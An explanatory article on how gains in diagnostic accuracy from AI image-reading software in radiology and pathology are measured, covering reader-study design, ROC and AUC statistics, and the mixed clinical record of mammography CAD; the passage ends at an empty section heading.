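# AI as an aid to radiologists and pathologists: how accuracy gains are measured and where they fail

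## What does image-reading software do, and how is a reading scored?

Radiologists and pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from images. A radiologist interprets X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance (MRI) scans, ultrasound and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the examination. A pathologist examines tissue removed by surgery or biopsy, names any disease, and often grades how aggressive it looks. Companies have sold software to help with mammograms since the early 2000s. Most current products use neural networks. They range from programs that draw a box round a suspicious spot to one that is allowed to report normal mammograms in Europe without a radiologist. Whether such software makes diagnosis more accurate depends on the job it does and on which errors one counts.

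### From image to score

A radiologist reading an emergency CT scan scrolls through hundreds of cross-sections, compares them with older scans, answers the referring doctor's question and watches for anything the doctor did not ask about. Mammography screening is narrower and more repetitive. The women have no symptoms, and the reader decides only whether to call each one back for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the paper on a large German study called PRAIM, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. In Germany, as in much of Europe, two radiologists read every examination independently ("double reading"), and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases.

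Pathologists traditionally work at a microscope. A laboratory cuts the tissue into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, mounts them on glass and stains them so that the cell nuclei stand out. The pathologist surveys the slide at low magnification, then zooms in on whatever looks wrong. In whole-slide imaging, which *WSI fundamentals*, by Fathima and Parwani, also calls virtual microscopy, a scanner digitises the entire glass slide for viewing on a screen. At a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square fills 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion, hundreds of times as many as a mammogram has.

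A computer stores a radiology image or a digitised pathology slide as a grid of numbers giving the brightness or colour of each pixel. A convolutional neural network, the usual type for this work, moves small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies neighbouring values by a set of weights and adds the results, giving a large output wherever a particular local pattern occurs, such as an edge. The next layer applies new filters to that output, and after many layers the numbers represent larger structures, such as a spiky mass or a cluster of calcium specks. A final step combines these numbers into one score. If the network also keeps track of where in the image the high values arose, the software can place a mark there. If the numbers go into a language model, it generates text a word or so at a time. The weights are set during training, when developers run the network on many images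 with known answers and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A whole slide is too big to process at once, so programs typically cut it into thousands of tiles and then combine the results.

### The jobs that software can take

The same network can do very different jobs, depending on when its output appears and what a human still looks at. In a *second read*, the radiologist interprets the image unaided before seeing the software's marks. In a *concurrent read*, the marks are available throughout. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of detection software, lists this timing among the factors that can affect the clinician's performance.

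The US Code of Federal Regulations classifies the software by the information it gives. Computer-aided detection (CADe) only marks places that may be abnormal. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a lesion, for instance by how suspicious it is. In an example from FDA guidance, a program that only marks lung nodules on a CT scan is CADe, and one that also gives each nodule a probability of malignancy is CADx. Many products do both, and there is a combined class (CADe/x) for them. In all these classes, the clinician makes the decision.

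Computer-aided triage (CADt) gives less information than CADe or CADx. It might flag a head scan with a possible bleed and alert a clinician to open it sooner. Under the US definition, it does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the queue, so a scan it fails to flag still gets its ordinary reading. To enter the market, makers of CADe and CADx software must show that it improves readers' performance, whereas makers of CADt software must show effective triage, such as a shorter time to review. A triage product can therefore meet its standard without making readings more accurate.

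Outside that definition, people use "triage" loosely, which causes confusion. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women, software sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and it also marked suspicious findings. The Berlin company Vara uses "autonomous triage" to mean that its software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal and no radiologist reads them, while every other examination still goes to at least one. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) covers the certification of this mode, which allows its sale in the European Union. Clearing cases alone does not fit the US definition of CADt, although the FDA's guidance uses the term "computer-triage" for software that picks out normal scans needing no human review.

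Software can also replace one reader of a pair. The program gives one opinion on the mammogram, a radiologist gives the other, and people settle the disagreements. Vara (2025) announced a European certificate for this use in October 2025, under the name "independent second reading". In American usage, by contrast, a second read means that one radiologist looks twice. In *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) think that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, but for now they regard all commercial breast tools as optional aids that a radiologist may overrule. A more cautious variant keeps both radiologists and adds the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did this. The radiologists did not see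 the AI results, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

Report drafting is the newest of these jobs. The software writes a preliminary report, and the radiologist checks and corrects it. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) covers Aidoc's product, which was still investigational at the end of November 2026. Drafts are harder to score than marks because a report contains many statements and some errors matter far more than others.

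### Counting right and wrong answers

Scoring a reading requires a *reference standard*, the procedure used to establish the right answer. It may be a biopsy, a laboratory test, later scans or the judgement of a panel of specialists, and any of these can be wrong. Screening studies usually combine two of them. Women who are called back have further tests, with a biopsy if necessary, and the researchers follow everyone else to see who develops cancer. A cancer found after a negative screen and before the next one is due is an *interval cancer*, and it normally counts as a miss.

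Four measures then follow from simple counting:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive.
- *Specificity* is the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls negative.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive calls that turn out to be disease.
- *Recall rate* is the share of everyone screened whom the programme calls back, with or without disease.

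Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The reader, whether a person, a program or a team of both, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. The reader finds 48 of the 60 cancers and misses 12. About 149 of the 9,940 women without cancer, or 1.5%, get a false alarm. The screening programme therefore recalls about 197 women, a recall rate of 2.0%. Of these, 48 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 24%, and about three out of four recalled women do not have the disease.

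These figures are realistic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. For the 60 cancers in the example, that difference would mean finding four more, with the same number of false alarms. Predictive values near a quarter are also normal. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives 24.8% without AI and 28.3% with it in an earlier MASAI analysis, and 14.9% and 17.9% in PRAIM.

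Overall accuracy, the share of all readings that were right, is almost useless here. It is 98.4% in the example, but a program that called every mammogram normal would score 99.4% and find no cancer. A low cancer rate among the women sent home can also mislead when judging software that clears normal cases, because few of the women screened have cancer to begin with. The rate is about 1 in 800 among the women the reader sends home, compared with 1 in 167 among all the women screened.

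Now give the same reader 10,000 women of whom half have cancer. Sensitivity and specificity stay as they were. The reader finds 4,000 of the 5,000 cancers and raises 75 false alarms among the 5,000 healthy women, and the positive predictive value jumps to 98%. The reader is no better than before. Disease is simply more common, and so a positive call is more likely to be right. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

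where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. Researchers often test software on collections with far more disease than a clinic would see, because a random sample of screening mammograms would contain very few cancers. A predictive value from such a collection does not carry over to a screening programme.

### Moving the threshold

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a network's score into a positive or negative call. Radiologists have thresholds too, though less explicit ones, and some call back women whom others would send home. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called the *operating point*. The table shows results for the same 10,000 women with 60 cancers at three thresholds. The middle row is the example above, and the other two rows, for a lower and a higher threshold, are invented but plausible.

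| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 95% | 54 | 6 | 497 | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 98.5% | 48 | 12 | 149 | 24% |
| High | 65% | 99.5% | 39 | 21 | 50 | 44% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one finds six more cancers but adds 348 false alarms. Statistics can't determine whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against needless tests and worry. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, since anybody can reach a sensitivity of 100% by calling everyone back.

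Two readers are harder to compare when one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British National Health Service. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each case, and a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are lower than MASAI's, partly because the British team followed the women for 39 months, which leaves more time for cancers to appear, and partly because the comparison is with one radiologist instead of two. The study's rates allow a rough check of whether the software was better or just flagged more women. Per 1,000 women, it flagged about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and about 9 more false alarms, so roughly one in six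 of the net extra recalls was a cancer. Among the first reader's own recalls, it was about one in seven. A radiologist who merely lowered the threshold for recall would be adding less suspicious cases, and would expect a smaller share of them to be cancers than among the original recalls. On these mammograms, the software therefore seems to have separated cancers from normal cases somewhat better than the first reader did. When the team ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, however, the data had shifted and the threshold needed resetting.

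### The ROC curve and the area under it

One way around the problem is the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *ROC curve*, which shows every threshold at once. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis, with a point for each threshold. The rows of the table are three points on one such curve. A program that scored images at random would trace the diagonal, and a better program's curve bows towards the top left corner, where the program would find all disease and raise no false alarms.

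The *AUC*, the area under this curve, reduces it to a single number, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher score than a randomly chosen disease-free one. Suppose three cancers score 9, 7 and 4, and four normal images score 8, 3, 2 and 1. The cancer has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one cancer and one normal image, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Researchers can also compute an AUC for human readers by asking them to rate their suspicion on a scale, say from 0 to 100.

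The AUC is popular largely because it does not depend on prevalence or require an agreed threshold. But it gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use. A screening programme that calls back a few women in every hundred uses only a narrow strip at the left edge of the plot, and two programs with the same AUC can perform differently there. A good AUC can also hide weak performance on some cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study with Norwegian screening data, found an AUC of 0.928 for a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The program gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, where help would be most useful.

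For these reasons the FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity. It advises basing those two on the readers' explicit decisions to recall or not, rather than deriving them from the ratings. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a study that reported all three measures, in which several radiologists read a set of mammograms with and without AI. With the software, their AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Because sensitivity and specificity both rose, a shift of threshold cannot explain the gain. But in the screening example, a specificity of 79% would mean nearly 2,100 false alarms among the 9,940 healthy women, compared with about 149 in a working programme.

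## How does a reader study measure what the software adds?

Makers of detection software usually test it in a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study. Several radiologists or pathologists interpret a set of past cases with and without the software, and the researchers compare both sets of readings with the known diagnoses. The study at the end of the last section, in which radiologists' AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, was an MRMC study. A trial in a working clinic would be more realistic, but it may need an impractical number of patients if the disease is rare. The FDA accepts a reader study on past cases as a possible substitute.

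### Choosing the cases and the readers

A random sample of 500 screening mammograms would contain only about three cancers, so researchers enrich it by adding diseased cases until they make up perhaps a third or half of the set. In principle this leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but a reader who notices that every second mammogram shows a cancer may start calling more of them positive. The FDA calls this problem context bias in its 2022 guidance. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a paper on CT scans of the bowel, treats it as uncontroversial that readers should not know how common disease is in the set.

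Researchers may also include extra difficult cases in the set, which the FDA calls a stress test. For software that finds bowel polyps of all sizes, they might include more small ones than usual. The study can then be smaller, because cases that every reader gets right anyway add little information. But if the software helps most with hard cases, the measured gain will be larger than in ordinary patients. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* drew its stroke scans from the 26% it had classed as challenging, so its results apply to hard scans, not typical ones. The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them.

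The cases must also be new to the software. A developer who tests successive versions on the same cases will gradually fit the program to them, even without training on them. The FDA therefore discourages companies from reusing test cases. If companies reuse them anyway, the agency recommends drawing the cases at random from a growing database, limiting how often each case is used, and letting the algorithm's developers see only summary results.

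The readers should resemble the people who will use the software. A few colleagues from one clinic may share habits that other radiologists don't have. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to hold for readers outside the study. Clinicians who helped establish the correct diagnoses cannot take part. The readers should practise on separate cases beforehand, or the study will partly measure how fast they learn to use the software.

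### Reading with and without the software

In most MRMC studies, each reader serves as their own control. Because radiologists differ so much from one another, this design needs far fewer readers. In an example from Hillis and Schartz, a study in which eight readers interpret 134 cases with each of two imaging methods has an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. With different readers for each method, the study needs 20 readers and about as many cases as before. For software intended as a second reader, the FDA mentions double reading by two clinicians as another possible control. This is probably a harder test, because the second clinician also catches some of what the first missed.

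The simplest schedule is the *sequential* design, which suits software made for a second read. The reader interprets a case alone and records an answer, then looks at the software's output and records another. *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for routine gastric biopsy* (Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a program that highlights suspected cancer in stomach biopsies. Five pathologists graded 199 tissue samples and regraded them straight afterwards with the highlighting available. Sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0% and specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%, but neither change was significant. Because 100 of the samples were malignant, the rise in sensitivity amounts to five more correct answers out of 500. The team attributes the lack of significance to the small number of samples and is extending the study to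 more than 700 samples and eight pathologists.

Because the two answers come so close together, the reader's concentration and habits hardly change between them, which makes small effects easier to detect. But the aided answer also benefits from a second look, and a pathologist might have found the tumour simply by going over the slide again. Readers who know that help is coming may also call too few cases positive when reading alone, which makes the software look better. To counter this, the FDA suggests making the unaided answer final for a random fraction of the cases and telling the reader which ones only after they have given it.

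Studies of software that is available throughout the reading need a *crossover* design. The researchers split the cases at random into groups A and B. In the first session, a reader interprets group A without the software and group B with it, and in the second session does the reverse. Any improvement or fatigue by the second session then affects aided and unaided readings equally and cancels out. The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions, and leaving at least four weeks between sessions on the same cases so that readers forget the images.

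Reading in separate sessions adds noise, because people are not consistent from one month to the next. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists in Osaka read 375 chest X-rays in two sessions a month apart. In each session they read every image alone and then with software, which ran at a sensitive threshold in one session and a stricter one in the other. For nodules and other opacities in the lung, their unaided specificity was 54.8% in the session with the sensitive setting and 59.1% in the session with the strict one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points between the same people reading the same images without software. Turning the software on lowered specificity by only about 2 points in either case. The paper's main conclusion is that the strict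 setting led to higher aided specificity, 57.3% against 52.3%, but most of that gap was already present in the unaided readings.

The designs above can be *fully crossed*, with every reader interpreting every case under both conditions. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but 16 readers and 480 cases would require 15,360 readings. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* describes a prostate MRI study that instead divided 480 cases among 16 readers. Each reader received 30 cases, 15 from group A and 15 from group B, and read them twice in a crossover with a four-week gap, for a total of 960 readings. Hillis and Schartz explain that a split design can typically reach the same power with fewer cases per reader, but it needs more cases in total, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each. A compromise is to divide the readers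 and cases into several groups and cross them fully within each group.

### Recording and scoring the answers

The FDA suggests that readers first make the decision they would make in practice for each case, such as whether to recall a woman, and then give a rating that fits that decision on a scale of, say, 7 or 100 points. A fine scale matters for the ROC curve because a reader who answers only yes or no gives just one point on it.

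An ordinary ROC analysis ignores location. A radiologist who marks a harmless shadow in the left lung and overlooks the tumour in the right gets full credit for calling the patient positive. When Tomiyama and colleagues also required readers to identify the correct one of six lung zones, unaided sensitivity for opacities fell from 88.7% to 81.4%.

*Free-response ROC* (FROC) analysis takes account of location and handles patients with several lesions. Readers place as many marks as they like and rate each one. At each level of confidence, the vertical axis of the FROC curve gives the share of all lesions that the reader marked, and the horizontal axis gives the average number of false marks per case. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, points out that the horizontal axis has no upper limit, so the area under the curve has no natural maximum. The study therefore used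 an alternative version that keeps only the highest-rated false mark in each case. The horizontal axis then shows the share of cases with a false alarm and runs from 0 to 1, as in an ordinary ROC curve.

Patients with many lesions can dominate the result when every lesion counts equally. Suppose one patient has four lung nodules and another has one, and the reader marks all four but misses the single one. The reader has found 80% of the nodules. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* sets out a weighted analysis in which the weights of each patient's lesions add up to 1. With this weighting, the score drops to 50%, because the reader found every nodule in one patient and none in the other.

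Researchers also have to define what counts as a hit. A mark might have to overlap the outline of the lesion, or its centre might have to lie inside it, and a generous rule makes every reader look more sensitive. The FDA asks companies to fix this rule before the study starts, together with the main measure of success, the statistical analysis and the numbers of readers and cases. Otherwise, it is easy to find a significant result by chance. A study with three groups of readers and three measures (AUC, sensitivity and specificity) has nine possible comparisons. If these were independent, software with no effect would have a 37% chance of producing at least one difference significant at the 5% level.

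### How much of the gain is chance?

Suppose the readers' average AUC is 0.04 higher with the software. Other radiologists might have gained less, and so might the same radiologists on other patients' images. To apply the result beyond the study, researchers must treat both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations in their analysis.

Many analyses don't properly account for both the number of readers and the number of cases. According to *Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on how to average the performance of human readers, researchers who pool sensitivity or specificity almost always base the confidence interval on the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. Other analyses make the opposite mistake and treat every reading as separate evidence. Tomiyama and colleagues analysed AUC with a method made for multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) studies, but they compared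 specificities with a binomial test on 1,416 readings, which came from 236 patients and six radiologists. Because a confusing X-ray can mislead several radiologists, their readings of it are not independent, and the resulting P values are probably too small.

The most widely used remedy is a model that the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995. It splits each reader's measured AUC into an average for the reading condition, the reader's own skill, the reader's personal response to the software, and error. For a fully crossed study with J readers, the variance of the average gain is

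(2 ÷ J) × [σ²(TR) + Var − Cov1 + (J − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)].

The square root of this is the standard error. The terms have the following meanings:

- *σ²(TR)* measures how much the true benefit of the software differs from one reader to another. It is half the variance of the readers' true gains.
- *Var* is the error variance of one reader's AUC under one condition. The error comes from the chance selection of cases and from the reader's own inconsistency.
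- *Cov1* is the covariance between the errors of the same reader with and without the software, or how far they tend to go in the same direction. An easy set of cases raises both AUCs, and this part of the error cancels when one subtracts them.
- *Cov2* is the covariance between the errors of two different readers under the same condition.
- *Cov3* is the covariance between the errors of two different readers under different conditions, one with the software and one without.

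Hillis and Schartz use the same formula to calculate how large a study must be, and their data can be used to check it. Five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two types of MRI scan from 114 patients. The average AUC was 0.044 higher with one type. The estimates from that study, in the order of the list, are 0.00020, 0.00080, 0.00035, 0.00034 and 0.00024. Putting them into the formula gives a standard error of 0.021, which reproduces the published confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.088.

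This example uses invented values of similar size, with σ²(TR) = 0.0002, Var = 0.0010, Cov1 = 0.0005, Cov2 = 0.0004 and Cov3 = 0.0003. With this σ²(TR) and an average gain of 0.04, about 95% of readers would have true gains between 0 and 0.08. For ten readers, the bracket is 0.0002 + 0.0010 − 0.0005 + 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0016. Multiplying by 2/10 gives a variance of 0.00032 and a standard error of 0.018. For five readers, the bracket is 0.0011, the variance is 0.00044 and the standard error is 0.021. Under the normal approximation, a gain is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The table shows the results for an observed gain of 0.04 in studies of different sizes.

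| Readers | Cases | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Original number | 0.021 | 1.91 | No |
| 10 | Original number | 0.018 | 2.24 | Yes |
| 20 | Original number | 0.016 | 2.48 | Yes |
| Unlimited | Original number | 0.014 | 2.83 | Yes |
| 5 | Twice as many | 0.016 | 2.48 | Yes |

Doubling the cases helps as much here as quadrupling the readers. Adding cases shrinks Var and the three covariances in proportion but leaves σ²(TR) unchanged. Adding readers lowers the variance only towards 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3), which is 0.0002 in this example. If the set contains many cancers that the software is good at marking, all the readers will gain more than they would elsewhere, and adding readers cannot average that out. An observed gain of 0.025 would not be significant in this set of cases even with a thousand readers. Extra cases, in turn, may not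 make up for having too few readers. Hillis and Schartz calculate that a study like the MRI one, designed to detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power, needs 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five, while even 2,000 cases are not enough with three.

Ignoring the variation between readers makes a result look more certain than it is. Without σ²(TR), the standard error for five readers and the original cases falls to 0.019, and the same gain of 0.04 becomes significant, but the conclusion would then hold only for those five readers. In the MRI example, treating the five readers as the only ones of interest cuts the required number of cases from 213 to 126.

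When there are few readers, the normal approximation gives P values that are slightly too small, because the study estimates the variance from only a handful of people. For the actual MRI study, it would give P = 0.034. The full method accounts for this uncertainty and gives P = 0.052, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the invented example, the correction doesn't change whether either result is significant.

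### An example from Singapore

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, tested the commercial program FxMammo at the National University Hospital in Singapore. The program displays a heatmap of suspicious regions with risk scores from 0 to 100%. The 17 readers were nine junior residents (radiologists in their third and fourth years of training), four senior residents in their final year, and four fully qualified specialists (consultants). All read mammograms from the same 500 women, half of whom had cancer, and nobody told them that the proportion of cancers was unusually high. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and most of the other women were counted as cancer-free because they had no breast cancer diagnosis in the following 24 months.

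| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4.7 (1.9 to 7.1) | 94.6%, 96.3% |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.7 (4.5 to 13) | 96.7%, 96.7% |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 2.0 (−1.9 to 6.4) | 96%, 97% |

With the software, an average junior resident found about 12 more of the 250 cancers, and a senior resident about 22 more. The consultants' gain of five cancers was not significant. The study is too small to establish that the software helps beginners and not experts. It had only four consultants, and the confidence interval for their gain includes the 4.7 points that the junior residents gained.

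The schedule is a bigger weakness. All 17 readers read the mammograms without AI over six weeks, took a month off, and then read the same mammograms with AI over another six weeks. The team shuffled the cases but, for logistical reasons, did not use a crossover. Anything the readers learned in the first round, including how to use the viewing software, therefore counts in favour of the AI, a problem Goh and colleagues acknowledge. The junior residents also became faster, from 70 to 50 seconds per mammogram, but it is impossible to tell how much of that came from practice.

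The AUC results are less impressive than the sensitivity results. AUC, the study's main measure, rose by 0.008 for junior residents (P = 0.38) and 0.027 for senior residents (P = 0.13). The abstract's conclusion that AI "significantly improved diagnostic performance" is true of the residents' sensitivity but not of their AUC. At the end of the paper, the authors more cautiously call the overall impact on accuracy modest.

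The AUCs are also odd. The readers recorded their suspicion of cancer only as yes or no. One such answer per case gives a single point on the ROC curve, and the area under the straight lines through that point is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the junior residents without AI, this would be 0.76, but the published value is 0.84. The team must have calculated it another way, perhaps by combining a whole group's answers for each case. Either way, yes-or-no answers are a poor basis for an ROC curve, and the sensitivities and specificities are easier to interpret.

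### What a higher AUC means for recall decisions

A significant gain in AUC is evidence that readers with the software are better at ranking diseased cases above healthy ones, averaged over all thresholds. It does not show which threshold they will use. In the Osaka study, with the sensitive setting, the AUC for lung opacities rose from 0.773 to 0.799 (P = 0.008). The average reader found about 4.5 more of the 139 patients with opacities but raised six more false alarms among the 236 without. In the stroke study, readers' AUC rose much more, from 0.85 to 0.93, and their sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, but their specificity also fell, from 88.8% to 84.0%.

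The AUC can also rise without much change in readers' decisions. Suppose a radiologist rates a cancer 60 out of 100 and recalls the patient, then rates it 80 with the software's mark on the screen. The cancer now ranks above a harmless lump that scored 70, which improves the AUC, but the radiologist would have recalled the patient anyway. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports in its full title a modest improvement in AUC "without significant change in diagnostic accuracy". The team could see the difference because it collected both a continuous score and a yes-or-no recall decision for every case, as the FDA recommends.

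Sensitivity and specificity are usually secondary measures, and a study large enough to detect a change in AUC may be too small to detect a change in either of them. A drop in specificity may therefore be real even if it is not statistically significant. In the stroke study, specificity fell by nearly five points, with a P value of 0.05.

Whether higher sensitivity is worth lower specificity depends on how common the disease is, and enriched sets make the trade look better than it would be in practice. In the Osaka set, 37% of the patients had lung opacities, and the software led to roughly four false alarms for every three extra patients found. If 5% of 1,000 patients had opacities, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would mean about 24 more false alarms and fewer than two more patients found. These estimates apply only if radiologists read in practice as they did in the study,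 where no patient's care depended on their answers.

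## Why can a gain in a reader study vanish in the clinic?

The first software for reading mammograms did well in laboratory studies but brought little or no benefit in ordinary practice. R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 scanned mammography films and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at after an initial reading. The FDA (1998) approved it in June 1998, reporting that it had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers.

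Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that early studies measured whether computer-aided detection software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. A common method was to collect earlier mammograms of women who had since developed cancer and check whether the program marked the site of the cancer. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) estimated the benefit from 177 missed cancers of this kind. *SECOND LOOK*, a digest of the FDA file on a rival program by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a similar test, in which the program marked a lesion worth acting on in 23% of earlier examinations that radiologists had read as negative. In a separate test, ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of women when they used the software and 15.1%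 when they didn't. A mark on a missed cancer helps the patient only if the radiologist picks it out from the other marks, and neither test measured how often radiologists did so.

ImageChecker had a list price of $179,500. Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging, "It's measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" (*R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation*, 1998). In 2001, American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues estimated that it cost American insurers over $400 million a year.

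Some early results from clinics were encouraging. Timothy Freer studied 12,860 women at a breast centre in Texas and found 20% more cancers with the software, without an adverse effect on recall, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. But the study was sequential, so some of the extra cancers may have been found because of the second look rather than the software's marks.

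### Results from ordinary practice

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a much larger study, which drew attention and criticism (AuntMinnie, *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). The team analysed 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using ImageChecker during this period, so the team could compare their results before and after they adopted it, and with results from the other 36. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. The table shows the main results. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive cancer.

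| Measure | Fenton's team, before software | Fenton's team, after | Lehman and colleagues, without software | Lehman and colleagues, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

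In Fenton's study, the drop in specificity was highly statistically significant, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The rise in sensitivity was not significant, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The team estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found, counting ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) as cancer.

Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without (P = 0.005). This large drop should be interpreted cautiously, because the before-and-after figures in the table look more like a lower threshold for recall than worse judgement. If suspicion scores for healthy and diseased cases follow two bell curves of equal width, as the usual textbook model assumes, those figures correspond to AUCs of 0.936 before and 0.934 after. The published AUCs come from a model that also compares clinics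 that bought the software with clinics that did not, and adjusts for known differences between them, though others may remain. The radiologists recalled more women but, by either calculation, got no better at telling cancers from harmless findings.

The radiologists in that study were new to the software and worked with film. Lehman and colleagues could largely rule out both explanations, since their mammograms were digital and the results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. They also compared how the same 107 radiologists performed with and without the software. Sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and some of these radiologists used the software at one site but not at another, so differences between the sites may have contributed.

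Software may still be useful even if the detection rate is unchanged. If it brings diagnoses forward, the number of cancers found rises at first, then falls back because cancers that would have been found in later rounds have already been diagnosed. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD's role in breast screening shifts from quantity to quality* (2005) reported this pattern among long-time users. But earlier detection should also reduce interval cancers, and Lehman and colleagues found no such reduction. The rate was 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with the software and 0.62 without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes a 2011 study that likewise found no improvement in the size or stage of invasive tumours. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton's commentary on the 2015 results, called on Congress to end Medicare's payments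 for the software.

The British trial CADET II was more favourable, largely because it made a different comparison. British screening uses double reading, and the trial tested whether one reader with software could match it. According to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), the researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with software, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had both kinds of reading on the same films, which removes differences between patients and clinics. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with single reading and software, a difference of about 145 women among the 29,000 who had both.

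CADET II had no group in which a single reader worked without software, so the trial could not measure what the software added. The CADET II paper cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader increased detection by 10%. If the same was true in CADET II, a single unaided reader would have found about 181 cancers, and the software would account for about 17 more. That would conflict with the American results, but second readers at the trial's three English centres may have added less than 10%.

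### When the software misses a cancer

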